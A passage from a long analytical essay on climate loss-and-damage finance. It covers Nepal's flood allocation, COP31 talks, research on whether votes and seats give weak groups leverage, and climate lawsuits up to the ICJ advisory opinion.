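The $20 million left for Nepal is about 0.4% of what it needs for recovery. Nepal asked for exactly that amount, which is the most the Fund's rules allow for a single project, as Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) explains. Raju Pandit Chhetri, a Nepali climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the money was for the rapid response and would be "a peanut" if Nepal spent it on rebuilding. By the end of September the government had received about $102 million from other donors at home and abroad, according to ABC News' *UN climate fund promises just $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (2026). Ordinary disaster aid had thus brought in five times as much before the board met, but all of it together was still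 only about 2% of the need.

Having seats on the board clearly helped Nepal. Its allies there could demand a meeting, and a Nepali official, Maheshwar Dhakal, sits on the board for the least developed countries. Fill the Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) gives much of the credit to seven weeks of pressure from campaigners. Fill the Fund is one of those campaigns, so it has a reason to credit them, but the formal letter from board members does suggest that the meeting would not have happened unless someone had pushed for it.

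Developed countries agreed to the aid for Nepal but resisted treating it as a precedent. "This is not a precedent on one hand," the EU's Dusík said, while adding that the board could learn from it, according to The New Indian Express's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026). Pakistan's member, Ali Tauqeer Sheikh, asked him not to set limits on what the board could learn. The dispute goes back at least to 2025, when a hurricane devastated parts of Jamaica and the Fund's French co-chair said the Fund was meant to help with the stage after humanitarian aid, not to provide that aid. The Fund's founding document partly supports both sides. It describes the Fund's help as complementary to humanitarian action, but it also lists climate-related emergencies among the things the Fund may pay for.

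Donors also have a practical reason to worry about precedent. If every large disaster brought $20 million outside the queue, about 17 of them would use up the whole $350 million, leaving nothing for countries that had applied in the normal way. This is a good argument for a rule about emergencies, but a weaker one for deciding each case separately, which favours disasters that make the news. Jamaica's request was one of the four that the board left for December.

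### Did warming cause the flood?

Some people in Nepal doubt that this was a climate disaster. Awale reports that climate sceptics attribute the avalanche to geological causes and the high death toll to recent building along a dangerous river valley. Manjeet Dhakal, who advises the chair of the least developed countries group, answers that scientists have strongly linked the flood to warming. World Weather Attribution, which studies the role of climate change in disasters, found in September that higher temperatures had thinned glaciers and thawed permafrost, weakening the ice and frozen ground that held the rock in place.

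These claims are mostly about different things. The research explains why the slope had weakened, but it does not establish what share of the $4.7 billion is due to warming, which also depends on where people built houses and power stations. Someone could accept all of World Weather Attribution's findings and still think better planning would have saved many lives. But villagers in the valley had little say over where hydropower companies built, and a weaker slope would have endangered anyone living below it.

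A court would probably have to decide how much of the loss emissions caused, and then whose emissions were responsible. The Fund doesn't have to, because its founding document covers losses "associated with the adverse effects of climate change". The refusal of liability helps victims here, because they can apply without proving who caused what, but it also denies them any right to be paid if they can prove it.

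### What COP31 took out

Nepal's flood was on many delegates' minds when the parties met in Antalya in November. Each year they can give guidance to the Fund's board, and developing countries wanted two things in it: a system for paying quickly after disasters, and a clear statement that the Fund needs more money. Hong sets out how the wording changed:

| Subject | Wording in earlier drafts | Adopted text |
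|---|---|---|
| Rapid payment | Asks the board to "prioritize" procedures for rapid payment and consider automatic triggers | Encourages the board to learn from the start-up phase and the Nepal meeting |
| Money | One option calls on developed countries for new, substantial and predictable grants; a later draft recognises the importance of "adequate and predictable resources" | No reference to the importance of adequate and predictable resources |

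The EU, Canada, the UK and New Zealand at first opposed giving the Fund any guidance. New Zealand thought this was premature until the board had approved its first requests, and the EU said the Fund already had guidance from Dubai. When the Philippines and the Arab countries asked for explicit wording on rapid payment, the EU called this micromanaging the board. China wanted a deadline so that the next disaster would not require another emergency meeting. The officials chairing the talks removed the wording because the parties disagreed too much, although the least developed countries and several Latin American countries objected.

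The Arab countries wanted to cite the paragraph from Dubai that urges developed countries to contribute money. The EU, supported by Canada, replied that adding text went against the effort to shorten it. Switzerland wanted the text to refer to resources from all sources, which would avoid singling out developed countries. Hong calls the final version a huge compromise by developing countries, which saw it late on the last night along with several other texts.

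Hong's account gives one side's view, but it quotes the drafts, so it is more reliable on their wording than on anyone's motives. Carbon Brief, which has no allegiance to that side, also describes the outcome on support for countries struck by disasters as fairly limited or procedural.

The donors' point about micromanagement has some merit, since a conference of nearly 200 governments is a poor place to design a payment system. The board can still create one, but the same governments sit on the board, where they had insisted that Nepal was not a precedent. The objection to mentioning adequate resources is harder to defend on these grounds, because the board cannot decide how much governments contribute. The resistance did not come from the US, which sent no official delegation. The EU's members include France and Germany, the Fund's two largest contributors as of mid-2025, which seem willing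 to give money as long as no one else can set the amount.

### Has anyone been paid?

The Fund had reserved money for a proposal that Nepal had not yet submitted. Some headlines in October gave the impression that it had already paid Nepal, and ABC News called the decision the Fund's first payout. *Nepal's historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026) reported that the Fund had still not paid any country as of 27 October, and SEJ reported on 30 November that countries were still waiting.

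B.T.'s *Historisk fond til klimaerstatninger kan blive tømt næste år* (2026), a Danish news report, says the Fund has so many applicants that it could be empty within its first year of operation. Only about $77 million of what donors had paid in by May is left after the start-up phase, the money for Nepal and the scheme to help governments apply, and the Fund's own running costs must still come out of that. The first formal round of new contributions will not start until 2027.

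The board meets again on 15–18 December to consider the starter package. Even if it approves the first grants then, no country can receive money until someone signs the agreements. As of July, the board and the World Bank had not settled who would sign them or which governments' safeguards were good enough.

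## Statistical studies of votes and seats without economic leverage

Small island states had a seat throughout the loss and damage talks and got a fund with very little money. We can't tell from those talks alone how much the seat helped them, because nobody can rerun the talks without the islands. Researchers have instead compared many countries in the climate talks, or places within one country before and after a group gained the vote. In these studies, votes changed public spending much more clearly than seats in the climate talks changed what rich countries paid.

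### How small islands borrowed power

Betzold (2010), in *'Borrowing' Power to Influence International Negotiations*, studied AOSIS from 1990 to 1997 and concluded that it shaped the talks far more than would be expected from its members' own power. Betzold argues that a weak party can borrow power from outside. AOSIS cited climate science, which supported its case for large emission cuts, and appealed to other governments' consciences because some of its members could disappear. It also had help from lawyers at FIELD, a London organisation, who advised the islands and sat in their delegations.

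AOSIS's 1994 draft treaty would have required developed countries to cut emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2005. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets that added up to a cut of about 5% by 2008–2012, and the United States never ratified it. AOSIS therefore got the kind of treaty it wanted, but with about a quarter of the cut and a later deadline. The EU had also wanted binding targets, so a case study like Betzold's can't establish how much the islands contributed even to this weaker treaty.

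The talks have since become harder for small countries to follow. *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, by Betzold, Castro and Weiler, describes a growing number of topics and negotiating groups, which could make it harder for the islands to stay united. Small delegations also limit what island states can do in the loss and damage talks, according to the Observatoire du multilatéralisme. Klock and Castro (2022) use participant lists from 1995 to 2019 to study how small and poor countries compensate, for example by bringing in people from outside government or sending experienced negotiators.

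### What predicts success in the talks

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, measured how close countries came to getting the text they wanted. Interviewers asked delegates from 58 countries in 2009 and 2010 for their positions on eight issues, including emission targets and who should pay for adaptation. Weiler compared the answers with the agreement that the parties reached in Cancún in December 2010, using this formula for each issue:

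success = (1 − distance from position to outcome / largest possible distance) × 100

On adaptation finance, a position of 0 meant voluntary payments by the private sector, and 100 meant compulsory payments of around $100 billion a year by industrialised countries. If the outcome was 70, a country that had asked for 100 would score 57, and one that had asked for 0 would score 0.

Other things being equal, the country with the largest GDP could expect to score over 30 points more than the one with the smallest, and the most vulnerable country 16 points more than the least vulnerable. Countries with a large share of world emissions did worse, as did those with extreme positions. Each point of distance from the average position lowered a country's score by 0.6 to 1 point. The US was 53 points from the average and China 21, which helps explain why the US had one of the lowest scores. Delegation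 size made no clear difference once Weiler allowed for GDP, so extra delegates may help small countries less than people assume.

The 16 points could mean that moral appeals work, but the vulnerability index doesn't single out poor or weak countries. Germany scores 4.15 on it and China 3.85, in a sample that runs from 1.67 to 4.9. The interviewers also spoke to only one delegate from most countries. Weiler checked the interview answers on three of the issues against written submissions, and they matched fairly well.

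A larger problem is that the score compares a country's position with the wording of a text. The US did badly on finance partly because, in the text, developed countries promised $100 billion a year as a group. No country had to pay a set share, so the US could lose the argument over wording and still decide how much to give. Weiler also makes this point and warns against concluding that powerful countries lack influence.

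### The 1.5°C aim

AOSIS began asking for a warming limit of 1.5°C in 2008, when most governments were considering 2°C. Delegates from Tuvalu interrupted a session in Copenhagen in 2009 to demand it. The Cancún agreement kept 2°C but provided for a review, and the review's experts reported in 2015 that 2°C was not a safe limit. In Paris later that year, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, led a "high ambition coalition" that included the EU and the US. Under the Paris treaty, countries aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The writer Mark Lynas, who has advised the Maldives government, credits the lower figure "almost entirely" to small islands and other developing countries.

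He may be overstating it, since the islands needed the coalition, but it is hard to see who else would have pressed for 1.5°C for seven years. The islands relied on scientific evidence, a moral claim and stronger allies, much as Betzold describes. The aim was also easy for other countries to accept, because it did not commit any of them to a particular emission cut. Current policies still lead to about 2.7°C of warming.

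The 1.5°C aim has had some influence since. The Paris conference asked the IPCC for a report on it, and in 2018 the panel found that global CO2 emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to meet the aim. Many governments have adopted that date as a target. It is much harder to tell how much less they have emitted as a result.

### Do vulnerable countries get more aid?

The Convention says that developed countries will help "particularly vulnerable" developing countries to adapt. Betzold and Weiler (2017), in *Allocation of Aid for Adaptation to Climate Change*, tested whether donors do this. They used the sums that donor governments reported committing to 144 developing countries from 2011 to 2014, and estimated how much each characteristic of a country changed its aid when the others stayed the same:

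| Comparison | Difference in yearly adaptation aid per person |
|---|---|
| Countries hit hardest by extreme weather, against those hit least | Almost $3 more |
| About 40% of people living less than five metres above sea level, against very few | About $2 more |
| GDP per person of about $1,000, against the poorest countries | About $4.50 more |
| Least corrupt countries, against the most corrupt | About $4.50 more |
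| African countries, small islands and least developed countries, against others | No clear difference |

Vulnerable countries get more, but $3 a year would do little to protect someone from a cyclone. The poorest countries get less than somewhat richer ones, possibly because donors doubt that they can use the money well. A donor that wants working flood defences has a reason for this doubt, but acting on it leaves the people who can afford the least protection with less help. Small islands receive a lot per person, despite what the last row might suggest, but their small populations and their exposure already account for it.

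Niue, a Pacific island with about 1,500 people, received just under $13,000 per person between 2010 and 2014. This is partly due to its tiny population, and much of the rest is probably due to its free association with New Zealand, which has long given it generous aid.

The figures come from donors, who decide for themselves what counts as adaptation and tend to count too much. In 2014, 62% of the money went to projects that would have gone ahead without an adaptation aim. The study also leaves out donors' commercial and political interests. Since poor countries generally have a seat in the climate talks, comparing them can't show how much having a seat helps. The study shows only whether donors act on a promise that vulnerable countries helped to obtain.

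Other research is less encouraging. Several studies of the UN's Adaptation Fund found that it did not favour vulnerable countries. Weiler, Klöck and Dornan's *Vulnerability, good governance, or donor interests* found that donors partly took vulnerability into account when giving aid from 2010 to 2015. DEval, Germany's institute for evaluating development aid, concluded that countries at higher risk were more likely to get German adaptation money but did not necessarily get more of it. According to Development Initiatives' *Aid for helping countries protect themselves against climate change is not targeted*, Vietnam, which was less vulnerable than most countries, received 13% of all adaptation aid, while fragile and war-torn countries received relatively little.

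### Voting machines in Brazil

Elections let people remove decision-makers, a power that poor countries don't have in the climate talks. To find out how much this power helps, researchers look for groups that gained the vote while their economic position stayed much the same.

Poor Brazilians could vote before the 1990s, but many of their votes did not count. The paper ballot required voters to write down a candidate's name or number, and 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998 a voter in the state of São Paulo had to choose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. The government introduced voting machines mainly to speed up the count. The machines had a keypad like a telephone's, displayed the candidate's photograph, and warned voters who entered a wrong number.

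Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, measured the effect of voting machines using a shortage in 1998, when only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Towns just above and below that line were otherwise similar, so differences between them were probably due to the machines. Where the machines were used, blank and invalid votes for the state legislature fell by more than 10% of turnout, and left-wing parties gained votes. The drop in blank and invalid votes was larger where more people were illiterate.

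State governments pay for much of Brazil's public health care, so Fujiwara also compared states. Suppose 70% of one state's voters live in municipalities above the line and 30% of another's do. The first state switches most of its voters to the machines between the 1994 and 1998 elections, and the second switches most of its voters between 1998 and 2002. If the machines affect health spending, it should grow faster in the first state in the earlier period and in the second state in the later one. Fujiwara found this reversal, which long-standing differences between states could hardly explain.

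Counting about a tenth more of the votes raised health spending by 34% over eight years. The share of uneducated mothers who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of their babies born at low weight fell by half a percentage point. There was no similar change among educated mothers, who were more likely to use private clinics, or in the general economy. The spending estimate rests on fewer cases than the voting estimate because Brazil has only 27 states, but the health results make it more believable.

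### Women's votes and children's lives

American states gave women the vote at different times before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it nationwide in 1920. Grant Miller's 2008 study, *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, used these differences to compare outcomes before and after suffrage. Legislators changed how they voted almost immediately, and local spending on public health rose sharply. Some of it paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene, soon after scientists learned how bacteria spread disease. Child deaths fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 a year nationwide.

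Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) extended this work with death records by race and newly digitised data on city schools. They found that children exposed to women's suffrage also got more education.

These children could not vote, strike or pay taxes. They benefited because people who cared about them gained power, and future generations would have to benefit in roughly the same way. But mothers knew their children and saw the results within a few years, while today's voters will never meet people born in 2150.

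Politicians also responded to how they expected women to vote. Almendron's *It's Susan B. Anthony Day. Here's how women's suffrage changed the world* describes how women at first voted at much lower rates than men, yet Congress passed a law funding care for mothers and infants within about a year of women's suffrage. Congress let the programme lapse in 1929, which historians often attribute to politicians discovering that women did not vote as a bloc. If so, a vote protects people only while politicians think it could make them lose an election.

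### The Voting Rights Act

From 1890, southern American states used literacy tests and other rules to stop Black citizens from voting. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the tests in the southern states that still had them. In those states, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from 34% in 1964 to 57% in 1968. In southern states without tests, it rose from 60% to 71%.

In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) tested whether states directed more money to the new voters. They measured how much the gap in state funding between counties with many Black residents and counties with few changed after 1965. They then compared this change between states that had used literacy tests and states that had not. If the gap moved by 8% in the first group and 3% in the second, for example, they would attribute the difference of 5 percentage points to the end of the tests.

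Counties received 5% more state funding per person for every ten percentage points of Black population. The average county in a state that had used the tests gained 12.4% over about fifteen years. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives 16.4%, from a later version of the study. Nearly three quarters of state funding went to education, and more Black teenagers enrolled in school in the counties that gained funding.

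The South had no Black governors at the time and very few Black state legislators, so white politicians must have made most of these decisions. George Wallace promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963. By 1971 he may not have changed his mind about race, but he needed Black votes, and he said that Alabama belonged to everyone, Black and white.

The study measures money sent to counties, and white residents shared some of it. The federal government had also forced southern states to register Black voters. The climate talks hold no votes, and if they did, small island states would have no outside power that could force other countries to count theirs.

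### Seats, votes and the power to tax

Seats can matter as well. India reserves a share of village council leaderships for women and chooses the councils at random. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found in 2004 that councils led by women spent more on things that women had asked for, such as drinking water. *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) tracked 3,167 Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2015. Fewer young children died after voters elected a woman as mayor, or once women held at least 20% of seats in the state legislature or the federal Chamber of Deputies. Brazil did not assign these offices at random, though, and places that elect women may differ in other ways.

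An electoral reform left 23 German constituencies, determined largely by chance, without a directly elected member after the 2025 election. *Losing Political Representation* (Günther, Potrafke and colleagues, 2025) found that people in those constituencies became less satisfied with democracy. The study did not measure whether government treated them worse.

An Indian village council or a Brazilian state can decide how to spend its budget, whereas the UNFCCC cannot tax anyone. This may explain most of the difference between the modest results in the climate talks and the much larger ones within countries. A poor country's delegate and a poor Brazilian voter both have a say in decisions, but only the voter helps choose people who already control money.

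Comparisons between countries give a less favourable picture of voting. Fujiwara calls the evidence on whether democracy leads to more redistribution "mixed and puzzling". Michael Ross, an American political scientist, found in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006) that democracy had little or no effect on child deaths. Democracies spent more on health and education, but most of the benefit seemed to go to people with middle or high incomes. These results may differ from those of the voting studies because Fujiwara, Miller, and Cascio and Washington measured what happened when particular groups gained influence in places that already held competitive elections. A new democracy may hold elections without its poorest people gaining much influence.

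### Do oil states neglect their people?

The voting studies examine what happens when people with little economic power gain political power. Rentier states provide something like the reverse test, because a government that pays its soldiers and officials out of oil income may have less reason to listen to its people.

Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences, and the pattern was not limited to the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments keep taxes low and hand out benefits, they spend more on security forces, and their economies move fewer people into the kinds of work and education that tend to make them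 demand a say.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons confuse cause and effect. Weak institutions may lead to dictatorship and also keep a country from developing other industries, which leaves it dependent on oil. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800, to test whether each became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Venezuela, for instance, was already a major oil exporter when it became a democracy in 1958.

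Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed these data in *The Big Oil Change*, published in 2014. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or took a much larger share. Andersen and Ross found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, but only after this change. This is a good reply to Haber and Menaldo, because the theory concerns money that reaches the government, and for most of the period they studied, much of the oil profit did not. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence, and many of the countries involved are neighbours with a shared history. Oil money probably helps dictators stay in power, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

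People who are denied a vote are also not always neglected. Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia give their citizens free health care and many well-paid government jobs. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per person after it found oil, yet its child mortality stayed typical of much poorer countries. Rulers who do not need taxes from their citizens can evidently treat those citizens well or badly.

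Fear of unrest explains some of the generosity. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and wages in early 2011, as protests were bringing down other Arab governments. Its citizens had little economic leverage, but they could riot. Foreign workers, who do most of the work in several Gulf states, get much less from the government. Their labour gives them little leverage because employers can replace them from abroad and governments can deport them.

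### Why Norway is different

Norway sells a lot of oil and gas yet is one of the world's most democratic countries, partly because it was a democracy before it found oil. Norwegian women gained the vote in national elections in 1913, and the country made its first big oil discovery in 1969. By then Norway had strong parties, trade unions and courts, and an honest civil service, so voters could insist that the money benefited everyone. The government puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year.

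Norway's government has also always depended on its people. The fund has recently paid for roughly a fifth to a quarter of government spending, and most of the rest comes from taxes on ordinary work, consumption and business. The army conscripts both men and women. Norway is therefore not a rentier state. Its experience is good evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall well if its institutions are in place first, but much weaker evidence that voters would keep control of a government that could function without their work and taxes.

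### States that still needed people

All the governments in these studies needed human workers, officials and soldiers. Poor Brazilians, American women and Black southerners lacked wealth, but they grew food, raised children, worked in factories and served in wars. Even Gulf monarchies need people to run oil terminals and guard palaces.

The voting studies cannot test whether the effect of a vote depends on a society's need for human labour, because that need hardly varied. They estimate what a vote adds in a society that depends on human labour. A vote might add just as much in a society that does not depend on people, or it might add very little.

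People may also have gained the vote because their work was needed. Arnsbarger studies whether women's work during the First World War helped to change votes in Congress, where a suffrage amendment failed in the House in January 1915 and passed in 1919. If economic leverage helps people win the vote, studies that start when they get it will attribute some of the effects of that leverage to the vote.

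Being needed for their labour does not guarantee people the vote either. Black men in the South gained the vote after the Civil War, and school funding and labour laws improved. Southern states began taking the vote away in 1890, and the schools lost much of their money. White landowners needed Black workers as much as before, but the workers could not stop the states from doing this, and the federal government did not step in effectively for about seventy years.

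Pensioners are perhaps the best existing example of people who keep their influence without working. They vote in large numbers, and governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them. But cutting pensions would also anger workers, whose labour the government needs, because they would have to support their parents and most expect to be old one day.

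## Courts and public offices that speak for future people and small states

People born in 2150 cannot vote today, and a Peruvian farmer cannot vote in Germany, where a power company's emissions may have raised his risk of flooding. A court could still protect them both, since an enforceable right in theory protects even a victim with no money. But a judge has to accept that someone may bring the case, and the losing side has to obey. Some governments have set up public offices to speak for future generations. These offices can act without a lawsuit, but they depend on the government for their powers.

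### Children who sued for the unborn

In 1990 a group of Filipino children sued their country's environment department, demanding that it cancel all licences to cut timber and grant no new ones. They relied on the constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" and claimed to represent unborn generations as well as their own. A lower court dismissed the case, partly because it saw logging as a political question. In 1993 the Supreme Court revived it in *Minors Oposa*, ruling that the children could sue on behalf of themselves, others of their generation and later generations.

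Lawyers around the world cite this ruling, but it did not cancel any licences. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court, where it went no further. UCC's *Oposa v. Factoran*, an entry in a case database at University College Cork, credits the case with contributing to a ban on logging in old-growth forests. But the ban dates from 1991, two years before the ruling, so at most the filing of the suit contributed to it. The ruling had a clearer effect on legal procedure. Since 2010, court rules have let any Filipino citizen sue under environmental law on behalf of minors or "generations yet unborn".

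The children probably could have won without speaking for the unborn. They had the same constitutional right themselves, so the court could have let the case go ahead on that basis alone.

### Germany's remaining carbon budget

Germany's climate act of 2019 required a 55% cut in emissions from their 1990 level by 2030 and said very little about what would happen after that. Several groups of people, many of them young and some living in Bangladesh and Nepal, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the act violated their basic rights. The case is known as *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer. The court's press release, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), explains why part of the act was unconstitutional:

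1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, and parliament had defined this duty by referring to the Paris temperature limits. Germany must therefore stop adding CO2 to the air at some point.
2. A temperature limit leaves a roughly fixed amount of CO2 that the country can still emit.
3. The emissions that the act allowed up to 2030 would use up most of this amount.
4. After 2030 the state would have to cut emissions much faster. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so this could restrict nearly every kind of freedom.
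5. Permission to emit now is therefore already a threat to freedom later, and parliament has to spread the burden over time.

If a country can emit only ten more units and uses nine of them by 2030, everyone after that has to share the last one. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out in more detail how emissions would fall after 2030.

Campaigners celebrated the ruling, as in Germanwatch's *Historic win for climate constitutional complaint* (2021), but the court rejected the rest of the claims. It did not find that Germany was failing to protect people from climate change itself. The complainants won because strict climate policy might one day restrict their lives. That reasoning does not help people in Bangladesh, whose lives are not restricted by German emission limits. The court left open whether Germany has any duty to protect people there, but found that Germany would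 not have breached such a duty.

Parliament acted within two months. It raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, according to the German Federal Government's *Intergenerational contract for the climate* (2021). This went further than the court had required, since it had accepted the existing 2030 target. An election was due that September and the Greens were doing well in the polls, so pressure from voters was probably part of the reason.

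The act also set a yearly emissions limit for each sector of the economy, such as transport or industry, and the ministry in charge had to act immediately if its sector exceeded the limit. Parliament changed this system in April 2024, according to OSW's *Germany waters down its climate protection law* (2024), and sectors can now make up for each other as long as the country meets its overall target. A good economic argument for the change is that it lets the country make the cheapest cuts first. But Climate Action Tracker warns in *Policies & action* that it hides excess emissions from transport and buildings. The group expects that transport could hardly catch up after 2030 without drastic measures such as driving bans, the kind of burden the court had told parliament to avoid.

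### Two rulings in Strasbourg

On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, reached very different results in two climate cases.

In the first, KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, argued that heatwaves put its members at particular risk. The European court decided by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life, which it interpreted as including protection from serious harm caused by climate change. Switzerland had missed earlier emissions targets and had not worked out how much more it could emit. The court also found that the Swiss courts had been wrong to refuse to hear the association's complaint. It left the choice of measures to the Swiss government.

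Both houses of the Swiss parliament responded in June 2024 by accusing the judges of activism and declaring that Switzerland was already doing enough. The government also said that it met the ruling's requirements. The committee of governments that supervises the court's judgments was not satisfied and asked for more evidence in March 2025. It can keep asking, but it cannot force Switzerland to comply or change Swiss law itself.

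The second case, *Duarte Agostinho*, came from six young people in Portugal, where forest fires had killed more than 100 people in 2017. They sued Portugal and 32 other countries because emissions from all of them affect the climate there. The court rejected the case because the six had not tried the Portuguese courts first and were outside the jurisdiction of the other 32 countries. A different ruling on jurisdiction would have greatly expanded the court's role by letting almost anyone in the world sue any European government over its emissions. But the ruling also means that people in Niger or Vanuatu cannot use the Swiss women's victory against a European government.

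The judges acknowledged that future generations will bear a growing burden and have no part in today's decisions. They treated this as a reason to let associations sue, but said that states' obligations under the human rights convention extend to people alive now.

### Montana and the end of Juliana

Montana's constitution requires the state to maintain "a clean and healthful environment" for present and future generations. But a state law barred agencies from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines. Sixteen young people sued in 2020. In *Held v. Montana*, a judge struck down the ban in 2023 after a full trial, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision 6–1 in December 2024. Montana had argued that its emissions were too small to make a difference to the climate, but the judges did not accept that pollution elsewhere allowed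 the state to ignore its own constitution.

The ruling let agencies consider emissions but did not require them to refuse any project. In 2025 the legislature rewrote the review law. Agencies must now estimate the emissions of some fossil fuel projects, but the review is only informational and is not grounds for refusing a permit.

The federal constitution has no clause like Montana's. In *Juliana v. United States*, filed in 2015, 21 young people argued that the federal government had violated their rights to life and liberty by promoting fossil fuels for decades. Future generations were also a plaintiff, with the climate scientist James Hansen as their guardian. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that the young people had suffered real harm, but ruled two to one that judges had no power to order and supervise a national plan to cut emissions. The same court ended the case in May 2024,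 before it had gone to trial, and the Supreme Court declined to revive it in March 2025.

A plan to phase out fossil fuels involves thousands of choices about taxes, jobs and power stations, and the appeals court reasonably worried that judges are badly placed to make them. The Montana claim was much easier to grant because the judge only had to strike out a sentence in a statute.

### A farmer against a power company

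Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that has grown as a glacier melts. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, which by one estimate had caused 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He asked it to pay that share of the cost of protecting the town from a flood, or about €17,000. He relied on a section of the German civil code, more often used in disputes between neighbours, that lets owners demand an end to interference with their property.

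A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016, but the higher court in Hamm agreed to hear evidence and sent judges and experts to Peru. In May 2025 it ruled against him because the experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. But the judges also said that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for its share of a danger, even one on the other side of the world. This was the first time a higher court in Europe had said this, although the ruling does not bind other German courts.

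A company has little reason to change what it does if it expects to pay only half a percent of the cost, and only when the victim's own house is in serious danger. It would have more reason if thousands of people sued, but Lliuya needed a campaign group's support and almost ten years to pursue a claim worth less than a small car.

The claimants who won in Germany, Switzerland and Montana sued their own governments, and most of them were voters or soon would be. Claims by foreigners failed, at least in these cases. A foreign state is in a somewhat better position than a foreign individual, because international law sets out what states owe each other.

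### How the islands reached the world court

In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu began campaigning for an opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. Palau had proposed something similar in 2011 but did not find enough support. The students persuaded Vanuatu's government to take up the campaign, and it spent the next few years persuading other governments.

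The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion from the ICJ by majority vote, with one vote per country. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States could therefore block the request alone, although either could block a decision in the climate talks. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, by the law firm Hausfeld, reports that more than 130 states supported the campaign. With so many sponsors, the Assembly adopted the request on 29 March 2023 without a vote.

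The Assembly asked the court what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate for present and future generations. It also asked what legal consequences states face for causing significant harm, both towards other states, especially small islands, and towards people of present and future generations. More states and organisations took part in the case than in any earlier one before the court, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). The 15 judges answered both questions unanimously.

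### What the court said about duties

The judges found in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) that states have binding duties under both the climate treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. States must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate. Their targets under the Paris Agreement must together be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, so they may not choose whatever targets they like. They must also regulate private companies, and a government could break the law by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing exploration for them.

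Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) notes that the court rejected some large emitters' argument that the climate treaties alone determine what states have to do. So a country that leaves the treaties, as the US is doing, still has duties under customary law and has the burden of showing that its policies meet them.

The judges also ruled that the Paris decision's exclusion of liability does not protect states from claims under general international law. They reasoned in part that several states, including Nauru and Tuvalu in the 1990s, had expressly kept such claims open when they joined the treaties.

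But the islands did not persuade the court to treat "polluter pays" as a rule between states, because the climate treaties do not contain it.

### What it said about paying

Emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself unlawful under the opinion. If an island state sued a large emitter over a destroyed harbour, it would have to establish three things:

1. The emitter broke a duty, for example by failing to regulate its coal companies.
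2. Climate change contributed to the damage, which scientists can often show.
3. There is "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the emitter's breach and the damage.

If the island established only the first, a court could still declare that the emitter had broken the law and order it to stop. The island must also establish the other two to get reparation, which could be a rebuilt harbour, money or an apology. When nobody can calculate the exact damage, a court can award a lump sum in exceptional cases. The island can also sue one emitter without suing all the others.

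The third step is the hardest. Attribution studies estimate the damage from all of a country's emissions since some date, but only the damage from unlawful conduct would count. If a country emitted ten units and would have emitted seven had it met its duties, a court would have to work out the damage from the other three. The opinion does not settle when emitting too much became unlawful, and the size of any payment would depend heavily on that date.

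Countries that have not suffered harm can bring cases too, because states owe the duty to protect the climate to all other states. They can't claim money for themselves, but they can ask a court to order the emitter to stop or to compensate the country it harmed. A rich ally with a large legal department could therefore sue on an island's behalf.

The court gave future generations much less than it gave island states, which now have the outline of a claim. It describes people alive now as trustees who should pass on decent living conditions, and says that states have to consider later generations' interests when they make policy. But it treats fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a rule that someone could enforce separately.

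### What states have done with the opinion

An advisory opinion is not binding. To get a binding judgment, an island state would have to sue, and the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. The US withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s and China has none in force, so island states have no easy way to sue the two largest emitters there.

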